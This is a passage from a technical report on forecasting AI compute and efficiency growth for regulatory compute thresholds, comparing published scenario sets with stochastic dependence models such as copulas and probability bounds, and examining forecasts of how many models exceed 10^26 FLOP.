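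In cross-impact analysis, experts judge how much one outcome would raise or lower the chance of another and enter their judgements in a matrix. The effect can differ by direction. For example, a chip shortage would hold back deployment within months, whereas weak deployment would reduce the supply of chips only after investors had lost interest. A correlation coefficient is the same in both directions, so it cannot record that difference.

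The British government used a consistency screen for its first AI scenarios in 2023. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team chose five critical uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. It tested every outcome against every other and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The vote matters as much as the screen, because a set chosen for diversity is weak evidence of which combinations are common.

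Screens of this sort miss cases where three outcomes are impossible together even though every pair is possible. With a slow supply of chips, a developer can still expand training quickly by taking chips away from serving customers, or serve many more customers by taking chips away from training, but it cannot do both.

More seriously, excluding a combination gives it a probability of zero, which the evidence on the drivers rarely justifies. For example, Barnett and Kwa and colleagues both expect scarce compute to push developers towards better algorithms, which could produce the first combination excluded above, low compute growth with high efficiency growth. An expert panel that accepted this reasonable-sounding exclusion would remove the fourteen-month gap from the analysis.

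### What the published scenarios bundle

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contains the most widely reused set of scenarios. It describes four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the slowing scenario, algorithms improve only gradually and larger models bring smaller gains, so investors see lower returns and compute growth slows too. In the accelerating scenario, continued scaling, algorithmic breakthroughs and AI coding assistants all speed up progress. Compute, algorithms and investment therefore mostly rise and fall together, though Hobbs and colleagues say it is uncertain how far algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

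Hobbs and colleagues quantify each scenario with two measures of capability. They give hypothetical scores from 1 to 5 for nine abilities, such as language and problem solving, and extrapolate the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In the stalling scenario, task length levels off at double its current value. In the slowing scenario each doubling takes 30% longer, in the continuing one the present rate holds, and in the accelerating one each doubling comes 10% faster. For software engineering, this gives tasks of 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month, respectively, by mid-2030. The 4-hour figure is already out of date, because the Government Office for Science cites a measurement of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper.

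A regulator setting a compute threshold needs a projection of training compute as well as one of capability. Hobbs and colleagues write that progress could continue because of larger training runs or because of algorithmic innovation as strong as in the past decade. Both routes could lead to the same capability in 2030, but the most capable models would be far above 10^26 FLOP if progress came from larger training runs, while many could be below it if progress came from algorithms. The fuller narrative narrows these possibilities by assuming that compute keeps growing on trend.

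The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for policymakers, adopts the same four scenarios and calls all of them plausible. Its shorter version of the continuing scenario joins larger training runs, better reasoning systems and new algorithms with "and", which links them slightly more closely than the original does. The report also describes a mixed path in which AI investment earns too little revenue, so compute growth slows and further gains depend more on algorithms.

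It also puts efficiency growth at two- to sixfold a year, and projects that at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. These figures do not fit together well, because four years of sixfold growth would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300, while a hundredfold cut takes only 3.2-fold growth a year. A regulator who relied on the 10- to 100-fold estimate would underestimate how far capable models could fall below a fixed compute threshold.

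The published scenario sets depart most from a single bundle of drivers in how they treat deployment. Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow public adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often take another three to five years to become widely used. In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science scores capability and adoption separately, each from 1 to 5.

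| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Part that compute plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Shortages help slow progress after 2028 but do not limit adoption |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Conflict disrupts chip supply, and businesses turn to freely downloadable models that need less compute |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | Adoption outgrows data centres and power grids, so organisations must ration use |
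| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | More supply and better algorithms cut running costs, though British capacity lags demand |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | Shortages put some limits on adoption |

Across the five scenarios, the correlation between the two scores is 0.67. This shows that a small set of scenarios can avoid perfect correlation, but it is not an estimate of the real correlation, because the scenarios were not sampled at random. The capability score covers both compute and efficiency, so the scenarios do not separate them.

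No scenario in the table combines high capability with low adoption, although the Government Office for Science accepts that heavily restricted access, regulation or cultural resistance could produce that combination. This case matters for threshold design because a rule based on the number of users would not cover a very capable model that only a few organisations could use.

Two other publications show how much the treatment varies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds no clear evidence that efficiency growth will depart from its historical rate, a doubling about every eight months, "should compute and data scaling rates maintain their scaling trajectories". This statement makes the link explicit but covers only the case where compute keeps growing. *The future of AI*, from the European think-tank CFG, has five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence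 explosion, which CFG chose for diversity as well as plausibility.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios in their OECD paper because the uncertainty is too great. The UK Government Office for Science gives none for its scenarios either, because it treats probabilities as outside the scope of that work.

### What stories can and cannot carry

The main argument for scenarios is that they can include causes and events for which nobody has a defensible probability distribution. In the Open Frontier scenario, a conflict interrupts the supply of chips, businesses switch to cheaper models, and the valuations of leading developers fall. An analyst who fitted a distribution to the past decade's compute growth would find no such break in the data. The scenario also gives a reason why adoption can rise while compute growth falls, which a correlation alone would not provide.

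Policy reactions are hard to express as distributions for the same reason. A developer might hold a training run just below a new threshold, or a government might restrict exports after an incident. An analyst can write either reaction into a scenario and follow its effects. The Government Office for Science leaves new British policies out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own proposals against each one. Robust decision making, which a later section covers, turns these tests into a formal search for choices that hold up across many futures.

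The Government Office for Science defends the scenario method by saying that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. This argument is convincing for a war over chip supplies, but much less so for the growth of training compute, which researchers measure every year. Refusing to give probabilities for compute growth because none can be given for a war discards information.

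Readers may still assign probabilities to scenarios that come without them. Some will treat the middle scenario as a forecast, and others will give every scenario equal weight. With equal weights, the OECD set implies a 50% chance that progress slows or stalls, and the British set implies a 40% chance that it slows. The difference comes from how many scenarios each team happened to write. Readers can also infer probabilities from the text. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts they consulted expected performance in line with the slowing and continuing scenarios, which gives readers a reason to discount the other two.

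The causal detail that makes scenarios informative about dependence also makes them seem too probable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that conflict disrupts chip supplies, a 50% chance that open models then catch up with the leaders, and a 50% chance that a market correction follows both. The whole story has a probability of 5%. Stronger links between the events would raise that figure, but never above 20%, because the full story can happen only if its first event does. Yet people often judge the full story more likely than the first event alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, because each added cause makes the story easier to imagine.

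### The dispute over the IPCC's scenarios

Climate scientists had this argument around 2000, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report set out 40 paths for greenhouse-gas emissions over the twenty-first century. It described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" and gave none of the 40 a probability.

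The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that a response to global warming has to start with an assessment of how likely it is. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarised his concern, which Reilly and colleagues shared, that without probabilities users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally probable. Reilly and colleagues responded by estimating 90% confidence limits of 1.1 to 4.5°C for warming between 1990 and 2100. Wigley and Raper, using different methods, found 1.7 to 4.9°C.

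Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the emissions scenarios. The IPCC attributes the fuller reasoning to Grübler and colleagues and to Allen and colleagues. They held that there were good scientific arguments against any objective probability for such futures, and stressed how hard it is to assign reliable probabilities to social and economic trends many decades ahead. They also noted that the lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted and documented to pass review.

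The competing temperature ranges partly support both sides. They differ by 0.6°C at the bottom and 0.4°C at the top, so assigning probabilities did not produce one agreed answer. But anyone could compare the assumptions behind the ranges, which is impossible when readers weight the scenarios in their heads.

Researchers who assigned probabilities to scenarios again had to decide how to treat dependence between drivers. Dessai and Hulme (2001), in *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios*, ran Monte Carlo simulations that treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally sound and the uncertain parameters as independent. They warned that assuming independence affected their estimate of the uncertainty. Treating inputs that rise together, such as compute and efficiency, as independent can make the range of outcomes too narrow.

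By 2007 the IPCC's definitions did not attach likelihoods to scenarios, but they recognised a separate category of "probabilistic futures", including conditional ones that rest on stated assumptions. An analyst could thus give a probability range for warming on a given emissions path without saying how likely that path was.

Much of the case against probabilities is weaker for AI thresholds. The IPCC's scenarios covered a century, while a regulator who can revise a threshold needs to look only a few years ahead and has several years of measured growth to work from. The objection still holds for wars, export controls and sudden breakthroughs. An analyst could therefore take a conditional approach, estimating one joint distribution for compute and efficiency growth if chip supplies hold up and another for a supply shock, without assigning a probability to the shock itself. But a regulator has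 to write one number into the law. If 10^26 works well in the first case and badly in the second, choosing it means accepting some judgement about the chance of a shock, and Schneider argues that this judgement should be made openly.

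## How do stochastic models represent dependence?

To estimate a joint distribution for compute and efficiency growth, an analyst needs a distribution for each driver and a rule for how the two move together. Risk analysts give such rules much less attention than the distributions, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a handbook written for Sandia National Laboratories. Many assume that the inputs are independent.

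The examples below use the same two made-up normal (bell-shaped) distributions, in orders of magnitude a year. Compute growth, g_C, has a mean of 0.60, or fourfold, and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.10. Efficiency growth, g_A, has a mean of 0.40, or 2.5-fold, and a standard deviation of 0.15.

### Independent draws

In the simplest Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws two unrelated standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It sets g_C to 0.60 + 0.10z₁ and g_A to 0.40 + 0.15z₂, adds them to get the growth of effective compute, and repeats. The average is 1.00, or tenfold. The spread follows from the general formula for the variance (the squared standard deviation) of a sum, where ρ is the correlation:

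$$\mathrm{Var}(g_C + g_A) = \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_A^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_C\,\sigma_A$$

Independent draws set the last term to zero. The standard deviation of the sum is then 0.18, but it would be 0.22 with a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, the chance that effective compute grows more than twentyfold in a year rises from 4.8% to 8.4%.

Independent draws would overstate the chance of other outcomes, such as a long gap between reaching the year-0 standard and crossing the legal line. This is because a positive correlation makes slow compute growth with fast efficiency growth rarer. Ferson and colleagues call assuming independence without justification "wishful thinking". They accept that an analyst who wrongly assumes it may still get the middle of the distribution about right, but warn that the tail probabilities can be badly off.

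Analysts can also assume independence over time without noticing. If a three-year simulation draws new growth rates every year, fast and slow years partly cancel, and the three-year total has a standard deviation of 0.31 orders of magnitude. If it draws the rates once per run and keeps them for all three years, the standard deviation is 0.54. Yearly draws suit chance events that affect a single year, such as a delayed data centre, while a single draw suits uncertainty about the underlying trend, which accounts for most of the disagreement over efficiency growth.

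### Correlated normal draws

The textbook way to add dependence starts from a correlation matrix, a table that lists the correlation between every pair of drivers. The analyst splits this matrix into a lower triangular matrix, called its Cholesky factor, multiplied by its own transpose. For two drivers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ \rho & \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ 0 & \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\end{pmatrix}$$

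Multiplying the independent draws by the factor gives correlated ones:

$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = \rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, z_2$$

The second driver now contains a share of the first driver's draw, and the square root keeps its standard deviation at 1. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the computer draws z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = −0.5. Compute growth is 0.60 + 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.72, or 5.2-fold. For efficiency, x₂ is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.167, which gives growth of 0.425, or 2.7-fold. If the drivers were independent, the same random numbers would have given 2.1-fold efficiency growth, because the high compute draw would not have raised efficiency.

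With three or more drivers, an analyst can write down a correlation matrix that no data could produce. If compute has a correlation of 0.7 with both efficiency and deployment, the correlation between efficiency and deployment cannot be below −0.02. A guess of −0.3 for that pair would contradict the other two values, and the matrix would have no Cholesky factor. Ferson and colleagues say that this problem cannot arise when all the correlations come from one coherent dataset, but that it can when analysts mix different studies or rely on judgement. They add that some commercial software packages never check for it. The evidence on the three AI drivers comes from different studies or judgement, so the problem can arise here.

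The method is also limited to normal distributions. One estimate of efficiency growth in the earlier table is threefold, with a range of 1.5- to 64-fold, which is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. Using the Cholesky formula to mix lopsided draws would change the shape of their distribution.

### Reordering the draws

Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, found a way round this while working on a model of how waste might escape from a repository in bedded salt. Their model had inputs that clearly belonged together, such as the hydraulic properties of the rock and the time groundwater takes to reach the waste, but the inputs did not all have normal distributions. Instead of altering the drawn values, they changed which values occur together:

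1. Draw N values for each input from its own distribution, as if the inputs were independent.
2. Make a separate table of scores, R, with N rows and one column per input. Each column is a random shuffle of the numbers 1 to N.
3. Find the Cholesky factor P of the target correlation matrix and the factor Q of the scores' own accidental correlations. Compute R* = RSᵀ, with S = PQ⁻¹. The new scores have exactly the target correlations.
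4. Rearrange the drawn values in each column so that their rank order matches the order of the scores in R*.

A toy case with five runs shows the effect of the last step.

| Run | Compute growth | Efficiency growth as drawn | Efficiency growth after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 2 | 4.4× | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| 3 | 3.8× | 3.9× | 3.0× |
| 4 | 5.0× | 2.5× | 3.9× |
| 5 | 3.5× | 3.0× | 1.6× |

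The rank correlation goes from −0.1 to 0.8, but the distribution of efficiency has not changed because the five values are the same as before. Rank correlation also has a practical advantage for drivers that multiply because, unlike the ordinary correlation coefficient, it is the same whether the analyst measures growth in factors or in orders of magnitude.

The method slightly misses its target because the ranks of the scores don't have exactly the same correlations as the scores. When Iman and Conover aimed for a correlation of 0.75 with 15 runs, they got 0.72 on average over 100 trials, and with 100 runs they got 0.74. In their waste model, the largest miss among the 105 pairs of its 15 inputs was 0.036. People who use the method today through *cornode*, an R function, still have to check the final correlations themselves.

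These misses matter far less than the fact that a rank correlation of 0.5, like an ordinary correlation, does not determine which values occur together. Ferson and colleagues illustrate this with two variables that each take the values 1 to 25 with equal probability and have a correlation of exactly zero. The chance that their sum is below 14 can be zero or as high as 40%, depending on the pattern in which their values are paired. Any program that accepts only a correlation coefficient has to fill in the rest of that pattern, and the user may never learn how.

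### Copulas

Copulas make that hidden choice explicit. Let F(x) be the probability that compute growth is at most x, and G(y) the probability that efficiency growth is at most y. These functions turn a growth rate into a percentile. Sklar's theorem (1959) states that any joint distribution H can be written as:

$$H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))$$

Every joint distribution consists of the separate distributions plus a copula, C, that links only their percentiles. An analyst can therefore fit each driver's distribution first and then choose the dependence without changing those fits. If u and v are the two drivers' percentiles, expressed as numbers between 0 and 1, independence is the copula C(u, v) = uv. The strongest positive dependence is C(u, v) = min(u, v), which always gives both drivers the same percentile. The scenario sets with only a slow, a central and a fast path in effect use this copula.

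The Gaussian copula, which has the dependence pattern of correlated normal variables, is the common choice between these two. To sample from it, the computer makes correlated normal draws with the Cholesky factor, converts each draw to its percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the driver's own distribution. An analyst starting from a rank correlation, ρ_S, first converts it with r = 2 sin(πρ_S/6), so 0.80 becomes 0.81. Iman and Conover's reordering also relies on an underlying normal pattern, as Ferson and colleagues point out, so anyone who uses it has chosen something close to a Gaussian copula.

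### Letting the model produce the correlation

In a structural model, the analyst writes down what links the drivers, and the correlation comes out as a result. The simplest version has one shared factor, M, such as the amount of money investors put into AI. Each driver depends partly on M and partly on luck of its own, ε:

$$x_i = a_i M + \sqrt{1 - a_i^2}\;\varepsilon_i$$

The correlation between two drivers is the product of their loadings, a_i and a_j. With loadings of 0.8 for compute, 0.6 for efficiency and 0.5 for deployment, the correlation is 0.48 between compute and efficiency, 0.40 between compute and deployment, and 0.30 between efficiency and deployment. An analyst needs only one loading per driver, and the result is always a valid correlation matrix.

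A feedback equation makes one driver depend on another directly. In the research model of Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency growth eventually settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experiment compute. The central growth rates here imply a multiple of about 0.66, so:

$$g_A = 0.66\, g_C + \varepsilon$$

If the error ε has a standard deviation of 0.12, the correlation is again 0.48. An analyst could not use data on compute and efficiency growth to distinguish this model from one in which shared investment produces the same correlation. But a legal limit on compute would slow efficiency growth in this model and might not in the shared-investment model, so a correlation matrix alone is not enough to predict the limit's effect.

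Some methodologists, whom Ferson and colleagues call purists, think analysts should model every dependence structurally. The developers of the modelling package Analytica even left out any way to enter a correlation. Ferson and colleagues reply that the work never ends. To model the risk that an exploding rocket booster sets fire to the Everglades, an analyst would need submodels for how the booster breaks up, for wind and humidity, and for the seasonal timing of launches. The purists have a better case for AI drivers, because there are only three quantities and a published equation already describes the feedback from compute to efficiency. But that equation has two uncertain parameters, and links such as the one from efficiency to deployment have no comparable equation.

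### When extremes arrive together

Two copulas with the same correlation can behave very differently in the extremes. Statisticians measure this with the coefficient of tail dependence. It starts from the probability that one driver is above its q-th percentile, given that the other is above its own, and takes the limit as q approaches 100%:

$$\lambda = \lim_{q \to 1} P\big(Y > G^{-1}(q) \mid X > F^{-1}(q)\big)$$

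For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at any correlation below 1, so sufficiently extreme values of the two drivers become independent. The formula compares the drivers only at equal percentiles, so for some copulas it misses clusters of extremes at unequal percentiles. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) proves that this does not happen for the Gaussian copula.

The Student t copula keeps extremes together. To sample from it, the computer makes two correlated normal draws and then divides both by the same random number, √(W/ν), where W is the sum of ν squared standard normal draws. When W happens to be small, both drivers move far from their centres in the same run. The parameter ν, called the degrees of freedom, sets how often this happens, and the coefficient of tail dependence is:

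$$\lambda = 2\,t_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

Here t_{ν+1} is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with ν+1 degrees of freedom. The table gives the probability that efficiency growth is extreme when compute growth is extreme, for a correlation of 0.5 and ν = 4.

| Both drivers in their top | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
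| 10% | 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

A regulator who plans for one-in-ten years could use either copula. For one-in-a-hundred years, a joint extreme is more than twice as likely under the t copula as under the other. The t copula links extremes even when the drivers have zero correlation, and *Copula--based Specification of vector MEMs* (2016) describes such variables as uncorrelated but not independent. With four degrees of freedom and zero correlation, when one driver is in its top 1%, the other has a 9% chance of being in its own top 1%.

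It is hard to say which copula suits AI drivers. A war over chip supplies or a sudden surge in investment would affect compute and efficiency at once, which is an argument for tail dependence. However, the t copula makes dependence equally strong in booms and slumps, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of an investment boom and a chip shortage. Data will not settle the choice soon. Even with daily financial prices, *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* finds that a t copula with many degrees of freedom may be statistically indistinguishable from a Gaussian one, and the t copula is harder to calibrate.

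### Mortgage pools before 2008

The best-known failure of a dependence model happened in finance. Banks pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the pool in slices. The safest slice lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted, so its value depended on how likely they were to default together. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that investment banks used Gaussian copula models to estimate the probability distribution of losses on such pools.

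A common version uses the shared-factor equation above, with M as the state of the economy and equal loadings, so that every pair of loans has the same correlation. A borrower defaults if the borrower's x falls below a cut-off. Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and a slice of the pool loses money once more than 20% of the loans have defaulted. The slice's chance of loss is 0.4% if the correlation is 0.1 and 4.3% if it is 0.3. Average defaults are 5% in both cases, so no one could tell from the record of an ordinary year that 0.4% was too low.

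In *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed the Gaussian copula formula, which David X. Li had introduced into credit markets. Markets had begun to behave in ways its users did not expect, and the problems grew much worse in 2008. The formula's lack of tail dependence fits this account, since a national housing slump is an extreme event that hits every loan in the same year.

But the formula was only partly to blame. The calculation above uses the Gaussian copula throughout, and changing only the correlation changes the answer more than tenfold. Analysts who estimated that correlation from years of rising house prices had few cases of widespread default to learn from. A t copula with an equally bad correlation would have helped only partly.

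MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, drew on 114 interviews with market participants and found that the modellers were not "model dopes" who trusted their models uncritically, and were sometimes highly critical of Gaussian copulas. Banks kept using the models partly because they had come to rely on them for communication, risk control and, above all, setting bonuses. Salmon likewise writes that the formula was making people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits.

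A developer that would rather stay below a regulatory threshold has an interest in how regulators model growth, and a convenient assumption about a single correlation coefficient in a simulation can easily go unnoticed. Bank supervisors have relied on a single shared factor to represent dependence. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) describes how international capital rules apply a one-factor Gaussian copula, and tests how much the required capital changes under t copulas.

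### What ten years of data can say

An analyst of AI growth has perhaps six to ten yearly observations from the current era of large language models. A standard method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the uncertainty in a correlation, r, estimated from n pairs of observations. It stretches the scale so that the error becomes roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95\% interval for } z:\; z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

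Converting the ends of the interval back gives the range for the correlation. The table assumes an estimate of 0.5.

| Yearly observations | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.01 to 0.80 |

Six years of data are compatible with almost any correlation, and the estimate has to exceed 0.81 before its interval excludes zero. Ten years of data still do not establish the correlation's sign, and an interval 0.2 wide would require more than 200 years.

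The real uncertainty is larger than Fisher's method implies. The method assumes that the years are independent, but growth rates persist, so ten years of data contain less information than ten independent observations. Quarterly figures would add little information. The method also treats the growth rates as known, but analysts usually calculate efficiency growth by subtracting compute growth from a total, which builds in a negative correlation between the two. Ten years is also too short to estimate tail dependence, because compute growth will be in its top tenth in only about one of those years.

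Modellers can treat the correlation as another uncertain input and draw a new value for it in each run. This is better than fixing it at 0.5, but the final distribution then mixes uncertainty about the correlation with real variation in growth, and readers cannot separate the two. Running the simulation separately at each end of the correlation's interval keeps them distinct. Neither approach accounts for the possibility that the copula is wrong.

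### Bounds for unknown dependence

It is possible to make no assumption about dependence at all. If event A has probability a and event B has probability b, the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved that the probability of both must lie within these limits:

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that compute grows more than fivefold next year and a 10% chance that efficiency grows more than fourfold. The chance of both is between 0 and 10%, depending on how the two are linked. If they are independent, it is 2%. If the analyst is confident that fast compute growth does not make fast efficiency growth less likely, the range narrows to between 2% and 10%, even if the strength of the link is unknown. The evidence supports this assumption moderately well for compute and efficiency.

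Ferson and colleagues apply these limits to a standard engineering example, a pressure tank that ruptures if certain combinations of switches and relays fail. Engineers had assumed that all failures are independent and calculated a rupture probability of about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the tank is used. With no assumption about dependence, the probability could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000. The engineers' estimate is near the bottom of this range, and it was precise because they assumed independence.

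Probability bounds analysis extends the idea from events to whole distributions. For the sum of two drivers, the highest possible chance of exceeding a level s is:

$$\max P(g_C + g_A > s) = \min_{x + y = s}\big[\,P(g_C > x) + P(g_A > y)\,\big]$$

If the sum exceeds s, then for any split of s into x and y, at least one driver must exceed its part. The probability that the sum exceeds s is therefore at most the probability that the first driver exceeds x plus the probability that the second exceeds y. The split that makes this total smallest gives the tightest limit.

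For the chance that effective compute grows more than twentyfold in a year, the illustrative distributions give these figures:

| Assumption about dependence | Chance of more than twentyfold growth |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4.8% |
| Correlated normal draws, ρ = 0.5 | 8.4% |
| Correlated normal draws, ρ = 1 | 11.5% |
| None | 0 to 22% |

The worst-case probability is almost twice the probability under perfect correlation. With perfect correlation, the highest compute growth is always paired with the highest efficiency growth, and many of those runs go far past twentyfold. A different pairing could spread the high values across more runs, so that more of them pass twentyfold by a small margin. An analyst who tries every correlation from −1 to 1 and reports the range has therefore not found the limits. Ferson and colleagues warn against treating the maximally correlated case as an upper bound.

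The analysis can also include uncertainty about the distributions themselves. The analyst draws an upper and a lower cumulative curve for each driver instead of a single one, and carries both through the calculation. Together the two curves form a probability box, or p-box. If the analyst gives only a range for a driver, with no probabilities inside it, the driver's dependence on the others usually does not affect the bounds on their sum. Several published ranges for efficiency growth are personal judgements and could reasonably be treated this way.

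Whether a range of 0 to 22% for the chance of twentyfold growth is narrow enough to help a regulator depends on the decision. An agency that would tighten its threshold only if that chance exceeded 25% can keep its current threshold, whichever copula is correct. An agency that would act at 10% cannot decide from the bounds, and it needs evidence about how the drivers are linked before it can justify a narrower range.

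## What do the AI forecasting models in use assume?

Existing forecasts provide little direct evidence on how the drivers are linked, because most were designed to answer other questions. Two of the forecasts below estimate how many models will pass a legal threshold but leave out algorithmic efficiency. The other three use equations that link the drivers to simulate AI research or the whole economy, but they do not estimate how many models will pass a threshold.

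### Counting models above a threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP up to the end of 2028. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Project the compute used by all AI workloads, which grows 4.1-fold a year with random noise around that rate.
2. Assign part of it to training, 40% at first and 30% in later years.
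3. Divide the training compute among individual models in the way developers have divided it before. The largest-model share sets how much goes into the biggest run, and a gradient sets the balance between large and small runs.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. It forecasts that the number within one order of magnitude of the largest training run will stay almost level, at 14 to 16 a year.

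A toy example shows why the first two numbers grow and the third does not. Suppose developers use 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP for training this year and 4.1 times as much next year, and the five largest runs account for the same shares of the total in both years.

| Share of the year's training compute | Run in year 1 (FLOP) | Run in year 2 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
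| 5% | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 3% | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 5.5 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

One run exceeds 10^26 FLOP in the first year and three do in the second. But four runs are within a factor of ten of the largest in both years, because growth multiplies every run equally and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The steady count of 14 to 16 a year therefore follows almost directly from the assumption that developers will keep dividing compute as they have in the past, so it is not independent evidence that they will.

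Deployment enters this forecast only through the split of compute between training and other uses. In the year when the training share drops from 40% to 30%, training compute grows 3.1-fold and compute for everything else, including serving customers, grows 4.8-fold. Because total compute grows so fast, the drop delays the growth of training compute by only about two and a half months. The training share would have to fall to about 10% to delay it by a full year.

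Deployment's share of compute is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, a gain that deployment's share of compute would not show.

Kumar and Manning describe the growth noise, the gradient and the largest-model share as separate draws and mention no correlation between them. But some could be correlated. In a slump, for example, perhaps only one or two rich developers would still pay for very large runs, so slow growth would come with a high largest-model share. Both would tend to reduce the number of models above a fixed threshold, and separate draws would rarely produce both at once.

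The lowest scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does combine them. The forecast covers only "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. It estimates the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying investment in the largest chip cluster by hardware performance per dollar and by the length of the run. It then draws the sizes of other models' training runs from the historical distribution of run sizes relative to the largest. Epoch AI varies three of the six inputs between scenarios and assigns probability distributions to the other three.

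| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

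The first three rows are inputs that rise together from left to right, so the scenarios bundle them as an earlier section described. Epoch AI concedes that low investment and high concentration may not be a likely pair, but chose them because they give the lowest count.

The bundling helps explain why the two forecasts differ so much in spread. The highest count in Epoch AI's scenarios for the start of 2027 is eight times the lowest. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the top of the range is only about three times the bottom, even though it looks almost two years further ahead. But the two teams also chose different inputs, and Epoch AI deliberately picked extremes.

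The central estimates from Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning are closer. Interpolating between Epoch AI's median counts of 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030 gives roughly 140 to 160 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, which is near the top of Kumar and Manning's range or slightly above it. One reason is that Epoch AI assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and that the share of compute used for training does not fall.

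### Links that the counting forecasts leave out

Epoch AI did not model how investment might affect hardware or the length of training runs. It notes that high investment could speed up hardware development, and that faster hardware progress could shorten runs because older chips would lose their appeal sooner. Faster hardware development would add to the growth of the largest run, while shorter runs would subtract from it.

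The inputs also have an estimation link, because Epoch AI derived past investment growth by dividing the growth of training compute by the growth of the other two inputs:

$$\text{investment growth} = \frac{4.6}{1.3 \times 1.13} \approx 3.1$$

Here 1.3 is the yearly gain in hardware performance per dollar, and 1.13 is the yearly growth in training time. If performance per dollar had improved 1.5-fold a year, investment would have grown only 2.7-fold, since compute growth would still be 4.6-fold. A simulation that draws the higher hardware figure but keeps investment growth at 3.1-fold gets compute growth of 5.3-fold. After five years, its largest run is twice as big as it should be. This link between hardware and investment matters only for uncertainty about the past, since hardware could still depart from its trend in future. The effect on the counts is probably small, because Epoch AI found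 that hardware and training time were the least important inputs.

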